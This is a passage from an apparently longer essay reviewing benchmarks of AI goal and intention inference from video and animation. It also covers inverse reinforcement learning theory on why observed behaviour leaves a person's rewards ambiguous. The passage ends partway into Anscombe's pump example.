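The built-in model clearly helps, but the program also had an easier job because it received the state of the scene as data, while the networks worked from video frames. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that first converted 3D scenes into symbols did about as well on another edition of the benchmark. Even so, engineers supplied most of the concepts that the networks had to discover, including that walls block agents, that keys open locks and that agents prefer some objects to others. The program contains no natural language and learned nothing from text. It also passed tasks that the infants failed, so its score is not evidence that infants reason the same way.

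### Pushing, pulling and getting in the way

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two agents push and carry objects in a simulated physical world where, unlike agents on a grid, they can collide and struggle over things as people do. The agents differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. Each has one of 36 goals, such as taking the blue object to the yellow corner or keeping the other agent away from it. Unlike Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles, these agents have goals, so viewers' answers can be right or wrong.

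The researchers' own program, SIMPLE, searches for the goals by acting out possible explanations:

1. It proposes 15 hypotheses. Each one specifies both agents' goals, whether they are friendly, hostile or neutral, and how strong they are.
2. For each hypothesis, a planner chooses the agents' actions and a physics program works out what would happen.
3. SIMPLE compares the simulated paths with the paths in the animation.
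4. It picks out a short stretch, usually one where the two differ a lot, and uses it to propose a better hypothesis.
5. It keeps or rejects the new hypothesis according to how well it fits, and goes through the whole process six times.

The fit depends on the distance between the real and simulated positions:

P(animation | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−β Σ ‖ real positions at *t* − simulated positions at *t* ‖)

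The parameter β sets how heavily SIMPLE counts a mismatch between simulated and observed motion. If a hypothesis treats a weak agent as strong enough to push a heavy object, the simulated object will move farther than the observed one, and the hypothesis will become less probable. SIMPLE can therefore infer an agent's strength and goal together.

Two hundred people judged the 100 test animations, with 20 people judging each one. On average they identified the right goal 78 per cent of the time and the right relationship 89 per cent of the time. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the programs on both questions, and its accuracy on goals was statistically indistinguishable from people's in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth kind, competing scenes, both agents want the same object in different places. SIMPLE got 59 per cent of goals right in these scenes, against 76 per cent for people,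 but there were so few of them that its true accuracy could be anywhere from 41 to 77 per cent. It often mistook a competitor for an agent whose only aim was to thwart the other one.

Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with three other programs:

- SocialGNN, a network that learns from labelled examples, often mistook a tug-of-war for teamwork, since both agents move along with the same object. It didn't identify the relationship correctly in any competing scene.
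- Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, received the video and a written list of the 36 goals. It also did poorly on competing scenes.
- An inverse planner without physics worked from facts such as "the agent is touching the object". It could tell when two agents were ignoring each other, but in those scenes it got only 35 per cent of their goals right.

The last comparison is the most informative, because that program also assumes agents plan. Some goals apparently can't be inferred without knowing what the agents can physically do. A robot watching Anna drag a flour sack towards the counter would have the same difficulty if it didn't know how heavy the sack was.

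Comparing SIMPLE with Gemini is a limited test of the value of a built-in model, because Gemini had to find the agents in the video while SIMPLE received their exact paths. SIMPLE also appears to use the same kind of simulator that produced the animations, so its assumptions about how agents behave are unusually accurate. People are harder to simulate, so running SIMPLE on recordings of agents steered by people would be a fairer test. The researchers made such recordings with three people steering by hand, and viewers found them about as lifelike as the original animations.

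The agents are silent, so all the programs meet the first sense of "without language". SIMPLE nearly meets the other two, although people wrote its list of goals and it needed some training data to estimate the agents' strength. So a built-in model of agents helps a great deal in small artificial worlds when somebody supplies the positions, but neither benchmark shows that it would help with ordinary video of people.

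### Motion without a setting

Vision-language models have the opposite strengths, since they accept pictures directly and encode a lot of information about kitchens. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them without a familiar setting, using the Frith-Happé animations, silent films of about 20 seconds that psychologists show to adults. In some, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks another. In others, one only chases or follows the other, and in the rest the triangles drift at random.

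Nine models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, described what was happening in 12 of these films. Three other models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the script. For the films about coaxing and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. The best model scored 3.08 and the worst 1.0. For the films about chasing and following, the models scored close to typical adults. They could evidently recognise pursuit, but often missed what one triangle was trying to make the other do.

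However, the models saw 16 numbered stills in a grid rather than the films themselves, so they could easily have missed a jerk or a hesitation that makes the triangle seem coy to a person. The researchers chose the grid because it gave results similar to real video in a small trial with one model, at much lower cost. The scoring is another weakness. The judges reproduced the expected scores on 14 published examples, but no people scored the nine models' descriptions.

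Two further tests suggest that the grid alone doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers gave four of the models the stills in reverse order, the average intention score barely changed, from 2.65 to 2.56. With just one still from the middle of each film, the average was 1.96. A model that follows events should describe them differently when they run backwards, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did. These models seem to have based much of their answers on how the scene looked.

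Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the nine models take account of what another person can see. In a picture of three blocks, a screen hides one block from a figure across the table, the "director", who asks for the largest block. If the hidden block is the largest, the director must mean the larger of the other two. In 71 per cent of cases the models correctly said which blocks the director could see, but they chose the right block in only 12 per cent. This rose to 59 per cent when the prompt made them first work out what the director could see. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes in either version.

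Adults also find this kind of task hard. In earlier studies, they did about 44 percentage points worse at acting on what another person could see than at reporting it. The gap for the models was 59 points. The director gives an instruction in words, so this isn't a test of perception alone, but the same problem arises without language. If Anna silently reaches past the sugar because a cereal box is hiding it from her, a robot on the other side of the counter might see the sugar, know that she can't, and still conclude that she doesn't want it.

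### A setting without motion

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models did much better at recognising intentions. Its test, IntentBench, has 100 questions, each about a single image, and many of the images show ambiguous everyday scenes. All 37 models scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best, such as GPT-4o, came close to the human participants. Larger models generally did better.

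A still image contains no movement, so the models must have relied on objects, posture and setting. This is a reasonable way to infer what somebody wants, and people often do the same. It also suits models trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, which may well include similar scenes. The moving triangles offer no such help, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests.

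The human baseline is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 22 college students and the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80 per cent of them answered correctly. This removes scenes on which sensible people disagree, as well as badly worded questions. The test meets the first sense of "without language" because the people in the images say nothing, but the models have learned from text, and the questions and answers are in words.

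### Children and the adults around them

Real film includes both setting and movement, so researchers can use it to test which of them models rely on. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, collected 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each, showing young children, mostly with adults, in homes, laboratories and classrooms. Their benchmark, NEST, has 14,024 questions about these clips. Annotators wrote the answers without listening to the sound.

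Some questions are about the setting, such as how old a child is or what the main activity is. Others are about behaviour, such as what somebody does at a particular moment or whether two people are attending to the same thing. The rest are about interaction, such as what made a child reach for a toy or how an adult responded. The researchers tested 17 versions of recent vision-language models. The table compares people with the best model overall, the open-source Qwen3.5 27B, and the best closed-source model, GPT-5 mini.

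| | Setting | Behaviour | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 88.5% | 73.7% | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.6% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 73.4% |

The best model beat humans at recognising the setting but scored about 20 points below them on everything that depended on people's actions. The overall score of 76 per cent does not show this difference. If Anna held out a bowl to her guest, such a model would very likely recognise a kitchen and somebody baking, but it would be much less reliable at telling whether the guest had reached for the bowl.

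Models had most trouble with the consequences of an action. Qwen3.5 27B answered 58 per cent of these questions correctly, while people answered 94 per cent correctly, more than they did for causes. Huynh and colleagues suggest that consequences are harder for models because an action can lead to many plausible responses, while a response usually points back to its cause. But given how well people did, the answers must usually have been clear from the clips. Models also had trouble with brief actions, which matters because a quick glance or a half-finished reach may reveal a person's goal. The typical model correctly identified what was happening at a given moment 44 per cent of the time for actions shorter than a second, compared with about 60 per cent for actions of five seconds or more.

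The models did use the video, since their scores fell by an average of 32 per cent without it. Replacing the video with a transcript of the speech lowered scores nearly as much, and adding the transcript to the video raised them by only about 1 per cent. So this is a good test of the first sense of "without language", although the models themselves depend on text.

A model can also detect more than it describes. When Huynh and colleagues asked for free descriptions, even the best model's included fewer than half of the details annotators had recorded, and many models gave vague ones such as "playing with toys". Extra training on 485 clips raised the share of details that one medium-sized model included from 11 to 23 per cent. The training didn't help the larger Qwen model, so better descriptions can close only part of the gap.

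### Choosing a goal and thinking of one

Choosing a goal from four answers is much easier than working one out without any options. The difference is clear in WAGIBench (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*), a test for smart glasses that try to guess what their wearer wants. For the test, 363 people recorded themselves acting out everyday situations, making 3,482 recordings that total about 30 hours. In one script, someone sorting the recycling comes to an object they aren't sure about, and the correct goal is to look up whether it can go in the bin.

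On multiple-choice questions with similar options, people chose the right goal 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. When models had to produce the goal themselves, the best gave a relevant one only about 57 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the study, with slightly fewer recordings, breaks the results down by model:

| Model | Chose the right goal out of four | Relevance of the goals it produced |
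|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 88% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 78% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 72% | 25% |

The smaller models' scores drop more when the answer options are removed, and glasses and household robots may have to run small models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. PHASE, IntentBench and most of NEST supply the possible answers, just as people supply the list of goals in inverse planning, so a good score on them doesn't show that a model would produce the right goal without a list.

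A language model scored the goals in the last column, giving half marks for borderline answers. It agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another, so the scores are reliable enough. A larger problem is that one recording often fits several goals. For example, one person drew a vase. According to the script, they wanted pictures of vases and flowers, but the human raters reasonably guessed that they wanted drawing tutorials.

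The models could receive four kinds of input: video, a transcript of any speech, the state of the wearer's apps, and a history of the wearer's earlier recordings and requests. When one of the last three was relevant, adding it to the video improved the goals the models produced by as much as 30 per cent. Speech helped the most of the three, because the app data and the history also contained a lot of irrelevant material. When the researchers removed that material, the app data produced up to 12 per cent more improvement and the history up to 5.6 per cent more.

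Some of this improvement comes from people saying what they want. In one recording, a man crosses items off a list and says he isn't sure how to file his taxes. The model suggested a relaxing playlist when it had only the video, but suggested looking up how to file taxes when it had the transcript too. Only the condition without the transcript meets the first sense of "without language", and it leaves out a lot when people talk.

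The history is more promising for a silent observer. In another recording, somebody straightens the bedclothes at bedtime. From the video, the model predicted that they wanted to look up lamp designs. With a history that included playing white noise at bedtime, it suggested a relaxation exercise, which was close enough. A robot could learn some habits like this by watching, although the history in this test also recorded the person's past requests in text.

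Veerabadran and colleagues also simplified the problem in two ways. They compared people and models only on recordings where sight and sound were enough to infer the goal and the annotators agreed closely. And they assumed that the wearer had already asked for some kind of help, so the model never had to decide whether to act. Anna's robot would have to decide that every time she picked up an egg.

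### Following a person's eyes

Gaze could help a silent observer narrow down the possible goals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, recorded 17 people asking a robot for help around a staged home while wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. The robot has to work out which object they mean, where it is, and what sequence of moving and handling the request involves. These results are for Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model, and count an answer as right if it matches the human annotators' labels:

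| Input | Right location | Right plan |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request only | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Robot's view only | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| Robot's and person's views | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Both views, with gaze assumed to be central | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Both views, with measured gaze | 77.7% | 78.1% |

Adding the person's own view of the room to the robot's view produced the largest gain, raising the location score by 16 points. Adding measured gaze raised it by another 6.6 points. Assuming instead that people look at the middle of the picture barely improved the score, so the model was using where they actually looked. A spoken request such as "bring me that" was enough on its own to locate the object only about a fifth of the time.

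Every task starts with a spoken request, so this shows what gaze adds to words rather than what perception can do without language. The benefit might be larger or smaller for someone who says nothing. The glasses also measure gaze directly, whereas a robot across the room has to estimate it from the person's head and eyes.

In NEST, Qwen3.5 27B identified what somebody was paying attention to 92 per cent of the time, slightly better than people did. But it could tell whether two people were attending to the same thing only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people and 65 per cent for a small network built specially to follow gaze. A robot with these abilities could usually tell that Anna was looking into the cupboard. It would often miss that her guest was looking too, which is the best clue that Anna is showing the guest where she keeps things and doesn't need help finding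 the sugar.

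## Whether more observation removes the ambiguity

Many of the errors in those tests come from poor perception or too little experience, and better models may well get rid of them. Suppose Anna's robot sees everything she does, never confuses two jars, and can watch her indefinitely. The third point of dispute is whether it would then know what she wants.

Mathematicians approach this by assuming the observer knows Anna's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. No video could contain that much, so if several explanations still fit, the observer can't tell which is right from extra footage of the same kitchen.

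### A reward of zero everywhere

Take a perfectly rational Anna first, one who always chooses the best action. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out which reward functions would make a given policy the best one, and found a large set of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition, which has to hold for every action *a*:

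(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. P_π gives the probabilities of moving from each state to the others under Anna's own choices, and P_a gives the same for action *a*. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state if she carries on as she does now. The condition is that switching to another action would never increase her total future reward.

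If R is zero everywhere, every future has zero value, so the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever Anna does. If she cares about nothing, baking a cake is as good to her as any other action. Watching her in new situations doesn't rule out a reward of zero, because it fits her behaviour there too.

This problem is less serious than it looks, because it arises only if Anna is perfectly rational. Under the noisy-choice rule from the first view, somebody with no preferences would pick every action equally often, so Anna walking straight to the sugar fifty times would be very strong evidence that she isn't indifferent. Amin and Singh also set aside two harmless ambiguities. Adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change what she does, and neither does multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number.

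### Potential shaping

A more troublesome ambiguity survives even when Anna makes occasional mistakes. Suppose she is at the table and wants sugar from the cupboard. Walking there costs her 1, the sugar is worth 4, and she can give up at any point. A second reward function fits her behaviour equally well:

| Where she is and what she does | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the table, walks to the cupboard | −1 | 9 |
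| At the table, gives up | 0 | 0 |
| At the cupboard, takes the sugar | 4 | −6 |
| At the cupboard, gives up | 0 | −10 |

In both columns, fetching the sugar is worth 3 in total, walking over and giving up is worth −1, and staying put is worth 0. The two Annas therefore behave identically. But the first likes sugar and finds the walk a slight nuisance, while the second loves walking to the cupboard, dislikes taking the sugar, and dislikes leaving without it even more.

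The second column works like a deposit on a bottle. Anna gets 10 for arriving at the cupboard and pays it back when she leaves, whatever she does there. The general formula, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999, is:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *h* over the possible next states) − *h*(*s*)

Here *s* is her present state, *a* is her action, and *h* can be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. In the table, *h* is 10 at the cupboard and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1.

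Recent work has shown that this limit applies more broadly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that rewards for states and actions stay ambiguous in this way however rich the data is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for anything that never happens. If Anna's kitchen never floods, her routine there gives the robot no evidence about what she would want saved.

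A designer can choose one of these reward functions by adding an assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this with a normalisation, and a common one fixes the reward of one action in every state. If the designer assumes that giving up is always worth 0, only the true column of the table is left. But if Anna actually hates leaving a cupboard empty-handed, the same assumption selects the wrong reward function, and the robot can't detect the error because its predictions remain perfect.

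*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes preferring rewards with a simple structure, such as few nonzero values. That wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the sugar example. The true column has two nonzero rewards, but so does a column that assigns 0 to the walk, 3 to the sugar and −1 to giving up at the cupboard.

### When the ambiguity matters

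Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the robot does with the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a person follows the noisy-choice rule and the environment doesn't change, every reward function that fits her policy ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order. A robot that helps Anna in the same kitchen could therefore use either column of the table and do equally well. This may be why the method can work at very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

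The ambiguity causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose somebody fits a child gate that sends Anna back to the table whenever she sets off for the cupboard. Anna would lose 1 with each attempt and give up. But if the robot has assigned the 9 to setting off, it will predict that she keeps walking to the gate.

A change in patience can have the same effect. A third reward function, with −11 for the walk, 14 for the sugar and 10 for giving up at the cupboard, also fits Anna's original behaviour. If rewards one step later now count half as much, she still fetches the sugar, because her true rewards give −1 + 2, which is more than 0. The third function predicts that she stays at the table, because −11 + 7 is less than 0.

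The robot could avoid the mistake about the gate by attaching rewards to where Anna ends up as well as to what she does. But Skalse and Abate show that this creates another ambiguity. If an unlabelled jar holds sugar half the time and salt half the time, someone who gets 2 from sugar and 0 from salt will reach for it exactly as readily as someone with the opposite values, because the average is 1 for both. If the sugar and salt were in separate, labelled jars, the two people would reach for different ones.

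Skalse and Abate measure how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that functions which fit the same behaviour in one environment can be 1 apart in another, even if the environments differ only slightly and in a single state. The same holds for a slight change in the discount factor. These are worst cases, so nobody can guarantee that a robot will avoid such a large error, but they don't show that a typical robot would make one.

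### Watching someone in several environments

Changing the environment can help an observer tell reward functions apart. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which somebody always takes the shortest route to a square, *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps she also likes another square, *y*, and passes through it when it's on the way. Her route through a second maze with different walls shows that she does like *y*. In a third, she goes to *y* when it is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, which shows how much she values one relative to the other.

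They also prove that somebody who could rearrange the world at will would need surprisingly few experiments:

1. Give the person direct choices between pairs of states until the best and the worst are clear.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until she is close to indifferent.

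If the principal is indifferent between a pear and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the worst outcome and the best outcome otherwise, the pear is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, since each experiment can test many states at once. The experiments reveal everything about her preferences except the choice of units, which is harmless, and whether she cares about anything at all.

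Amin and Singh call such an experimenter unrealistic, so they also tested one who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average.

Smaller changes can be enough if the person follows the noisy-choice rule. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can then recover the reward function up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments aren't different enough if a wrong reward function is a shaped version of the true one in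 both, even with a different potential in each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question with several people who share a reward function but act in different environments, so it won't help with Anna and her guest if they want different things.

Seeing varied situations matters much more than hours of footage. A thousand afternoons of watching Anna in an unchanging kitchen may reveal less about her intentions than one afternoon when the sugar runs out. A robot that only watches has to wait for such days, because it can't remove the sugar itself to see what she does.

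The principal's cooperation alone doesn't make her intentions clear. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original assistance game has only one environment, so the ambiguity remains. Inference can be harder when two people respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to identify the exact reward, so it recovers only a reward function that preserves how they would respond.

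All these results also assume that the robot knows what Anna believes, but it usually has to infer her beliefs along with what she wants. Researchers can sometimes infer one by assuming the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Economists could therefore use the direction of their serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. Anna's robot doesn't know what she wants, so it would need another way to learn what she believes.

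### A planner and a reward

Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (*p*, R), where R is her reward function and *p* is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. A pair fits her policy π if *p*(R) = π.

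Their basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Because this planner ignores the reward function, it fits Anna's behaviour whether she loves cake, hates cake, or only wants to paint the ceiling.

If the robot knows nothing about the planner, Anna's behaviour therefore doesn't restrict her reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that, whatever the robot then does, there is some reward function for which its regret, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, is at least half the largest possible. They compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

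In the earlier grid, the conclusion depends on the planner the observer assumes. When Anna steps east, an observer who assumes β = 1 raises the probability that she wants object A to about 0.88. A second observer assumes β = −1, which means that Anna tends to choose the worse action. This observer lowers the probability to about 0.12, because a person who chooses badly and steps towards A probably wants B. After another step east, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so the same steps have made the two observers more confident in opposite conclusions.

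An observer who considered both values of β could still partly tell these explanations apart, because they don't predict her steps equally well. But every pair has an exact mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner change sign:

| Explanation | β | Value of stepping east | Value of each other step | Probability of stepping east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, chooses well | 1 | −5 | −7 | 0.71 |
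| Wants B, chooses badly | −1 | −7 | −5 for north, −7 for the rest | 0.32 |
| Wants the opposite of the first person, chooses badly | −1 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

The person in the last row would like to stay away from A but reliably does the wrong thing. She behaves exactly like the person in the first row at every step and in every environment. A robot that starts by assigning equal probability to the two will still do so after a million steps, so the variety that helped with a rational Anna does not help here.

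The same action can fit two exactly opposite reward functions, even when the person acts sensibly under both. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice stays in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, believe from his confidence that he does hold them, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

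More observation could help reveal what Alice wants. If she later lets Bob win when she can see his cards, she probably isn't after the money, but that assumes she knows what she is doing then. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the decision-maker. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she calculates odds or reads Bob's manner. If she is a person, an observer would need to know what her brain states represent, and a camera can't record those states.

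### Why the simplest pair isn't the right one

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one, so it's natural to hope that this would rule out the strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and consider three explanations of any policy π:

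- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She looks only at the immediate reward, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever π has her do and 0 for anything else.
- She always picks the lowest immediate reward, and loses 1 for whatever π has her do.

None of these three pairs is a sensible account of anybody, but each is about as simple as an explanation can be. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a few more lines of code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy, and each of these three is the policy with a few lines added.

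The shortest way to describe what Anna does is probably to describe what she wants, but the first explanation can use that description too. Its planner could calculate what a cake-lover would do, then produce the same actions for someone who wants nothing.

The accurate pair of planner and reward function is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each of Anna's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A correct account of those people would have to include how strong this effect was and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the accurate pair is more complicated, but they don't prove it. The result about mirror images is firmer, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the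 length of any reasonable program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite.

### Assumptions that people share

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone, such as ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, and it doesn't prevent a designer from giving a robot the same assumptions.

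Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out the mirror image in the table. The size of β matters much less in theory. Skalse and Abate proved that if the person follows the noisy-choice rule and the robot's only mistake is using the wrong positive value for β, the robot will still rank all ways of behaving correctly. If Anna's true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large, which doesn't change their order.

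Another reply is to learn the person's biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled people who discount the future unevenly, so that they may plan to work tomorrow but put it off when tomorrow comes. Their method infers such biases and preferences together. It works around the theorem by restricting the planner to a short list of human failings, which somebody has to write. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tried many biases from psychology and found that a wrong model of the person could lead to large errors, which shrank as the model improved.

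Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt of this kind, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes. That starting point is itself an assumption. Researchers can also train a planner on tasks where they already know what the person wants, but then some of the information comes from outside her behaviour.

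### How errors in the model carry over

No model of a person will be exactly right, but Skalse and Abate show that a robot that only needs to know the best thing to do can learn it from a model that is wrong in some ways. Suppose Anna takes each available action at least some of the time, but in each situation takes the best one most often. Even if her choices don't otherwise follow the noisy-choice rule, a robot that assumes the rule will, with enough data, infer a reward function under which the right behaviour is best. The result doesn't cover someone who usually puts off a task she would be better off doing now.

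If the robot has to rank every way of behaving, including suboptimal ones, the noisy-choice model can safely contain only one error, a wrong positive value of β. A model that assumes perfect rationality can't safely contain any error.

Mistakes about the setting are worse. If the robot is even slightly wrong about Anna's discount factor or the effects of her actions, the reward function it infers may be nearly unrelated to hers. This is worrying because programmers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that being wrong about her options can also be disastrous. If the robot wrongly thinks there is chocolate in the house, it will conclude from her plain cake that she doesn't care for chocolate.

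Skalse and Abate also found that a tiny change in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward function. But their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between everything, and they accept that such people are probably rare. All of these results concern guarantees rather than averages, so they don't show that the inference usually fails, but they are a good reason to test an inferred reward function before relying on it.

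### Knowing everything somebody would do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point without the theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the *easy* goal inference problem because it leaves out all the practical difficulties, but argues that it is still far from solved.

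His reason is that prediction and goal inference need different things. If a machine only has to do a job as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfect model of Anna would leave out the sugar whenever she forgets it. To help her do better than she would alone, the robot has to decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. More accurate predictions don't show which parts those are, because they cover her mistakes and successes alike.

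This is a strong objection to the hope that a video model would learn people's goals just by predicting their behaviour well. ToMnet did learn its agents' favourite objects this way, but those agents planned perfectly, so it never had to separate their preferences from their mistakes.

Christiano doubts that listing human errors would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubts that there is always a fact about what the brain is optimising. The best answer may be reproductive success, since evolution shaped the brain for it, but nobody wants their robot to pursue that. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question wasn't well defined.

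He accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow settings where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. His example is driving to a known address, and fetching sugar is surely another, but designing a city is not. The problem therefore gets harder the more the robot is supposed to improve on Anna's own decisions. One reader of his essay suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, a machine could protect her ability to choose for herself, even if that sometimes serves her preferences less well.

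### Whether speech escapes the problem

Anna could not remove the ambiguity by telling the robot what she wants, because speaking is something she does, and the table of her behaviour already includes every sentence she would say. Christiano explicitly allows his machine to use what people say and to ask them questions. The theorem also applies to speech, since a planner that reverses every wish can also reverse every statement about a wish.

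In the earlier example, two people take exactly the same steps, but one wants A and the other wants to avoid it. Suppose the robot is watching one of them, and she says "I want A". If the robot assumes that people say what they want 95 per cent of the time, the probability that she wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If it assumes that they say the opposite 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.05. If it has no idea which kind of speaker she is, the probability stays at 0.5. Adding that she is telling the truth wouldn't help, because a consistent liar would say so too.

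So interpreting speech also requires assuming that Anna is sincere and that she is competent, meaning that she knows what she wants and can put it into words. Sincerity is usually a fair assumption when a person talks to her own household robot, though less so when a guest can hear her. Competence is more doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values depend on the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases, which the robot would need Anna to report. Interpreting deliberate gestures requires similar assumptions, since Anna could hold up an empty tin as a joke.

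Once the robot assumes that Anna is sincere and competent, it can learn a lot from her words that it can't learn from watching her. On the grid, no step towards A could rule out C, which lies beyond it, but Anna can say which one she wants. She can also answer questions about situations that never arise. Amin and Singh had to build a new maze to find out whether somebody would choose *y* when *x* was 11 steps away, but a robot could ask. It could ask what to save in a flood, or whether she minds taking the sugar, which would distinguish the true column of the earlier table from the shaped one.

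The robot can also learn about her planner from what she says. If she says "I meant to open the other cupboard", she identifies one of her actions as a mistake, which the video does not. After many such remarks, the robot would have a set of cases in which it knew both what she wanted and what she did, which researchers lack when they try to learn a planner from behaviour alone. It could use these cases to learn what mistakes she tends to make, and then interpret her actions when she is silent.

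This gives language an advantage, but not the one LaCroix claims when he cites ambiguity as an argument against learning from behaviour. A robot that only watches people has to assume that they mostly head for what they want, while one that listens to them has to assume that they mostly mean what they say. Neither can check its assumption from behaviour alone.

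## From a visible goal to what a principal wants

Even if the robot's assumptions are right and it correctly works out what somebody is doing, it may not know what that person wants. The standard example is in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. The people in the house run a murderous government. Someone has poisoned the source and told the man, explaining that better people will take power if the residents die.

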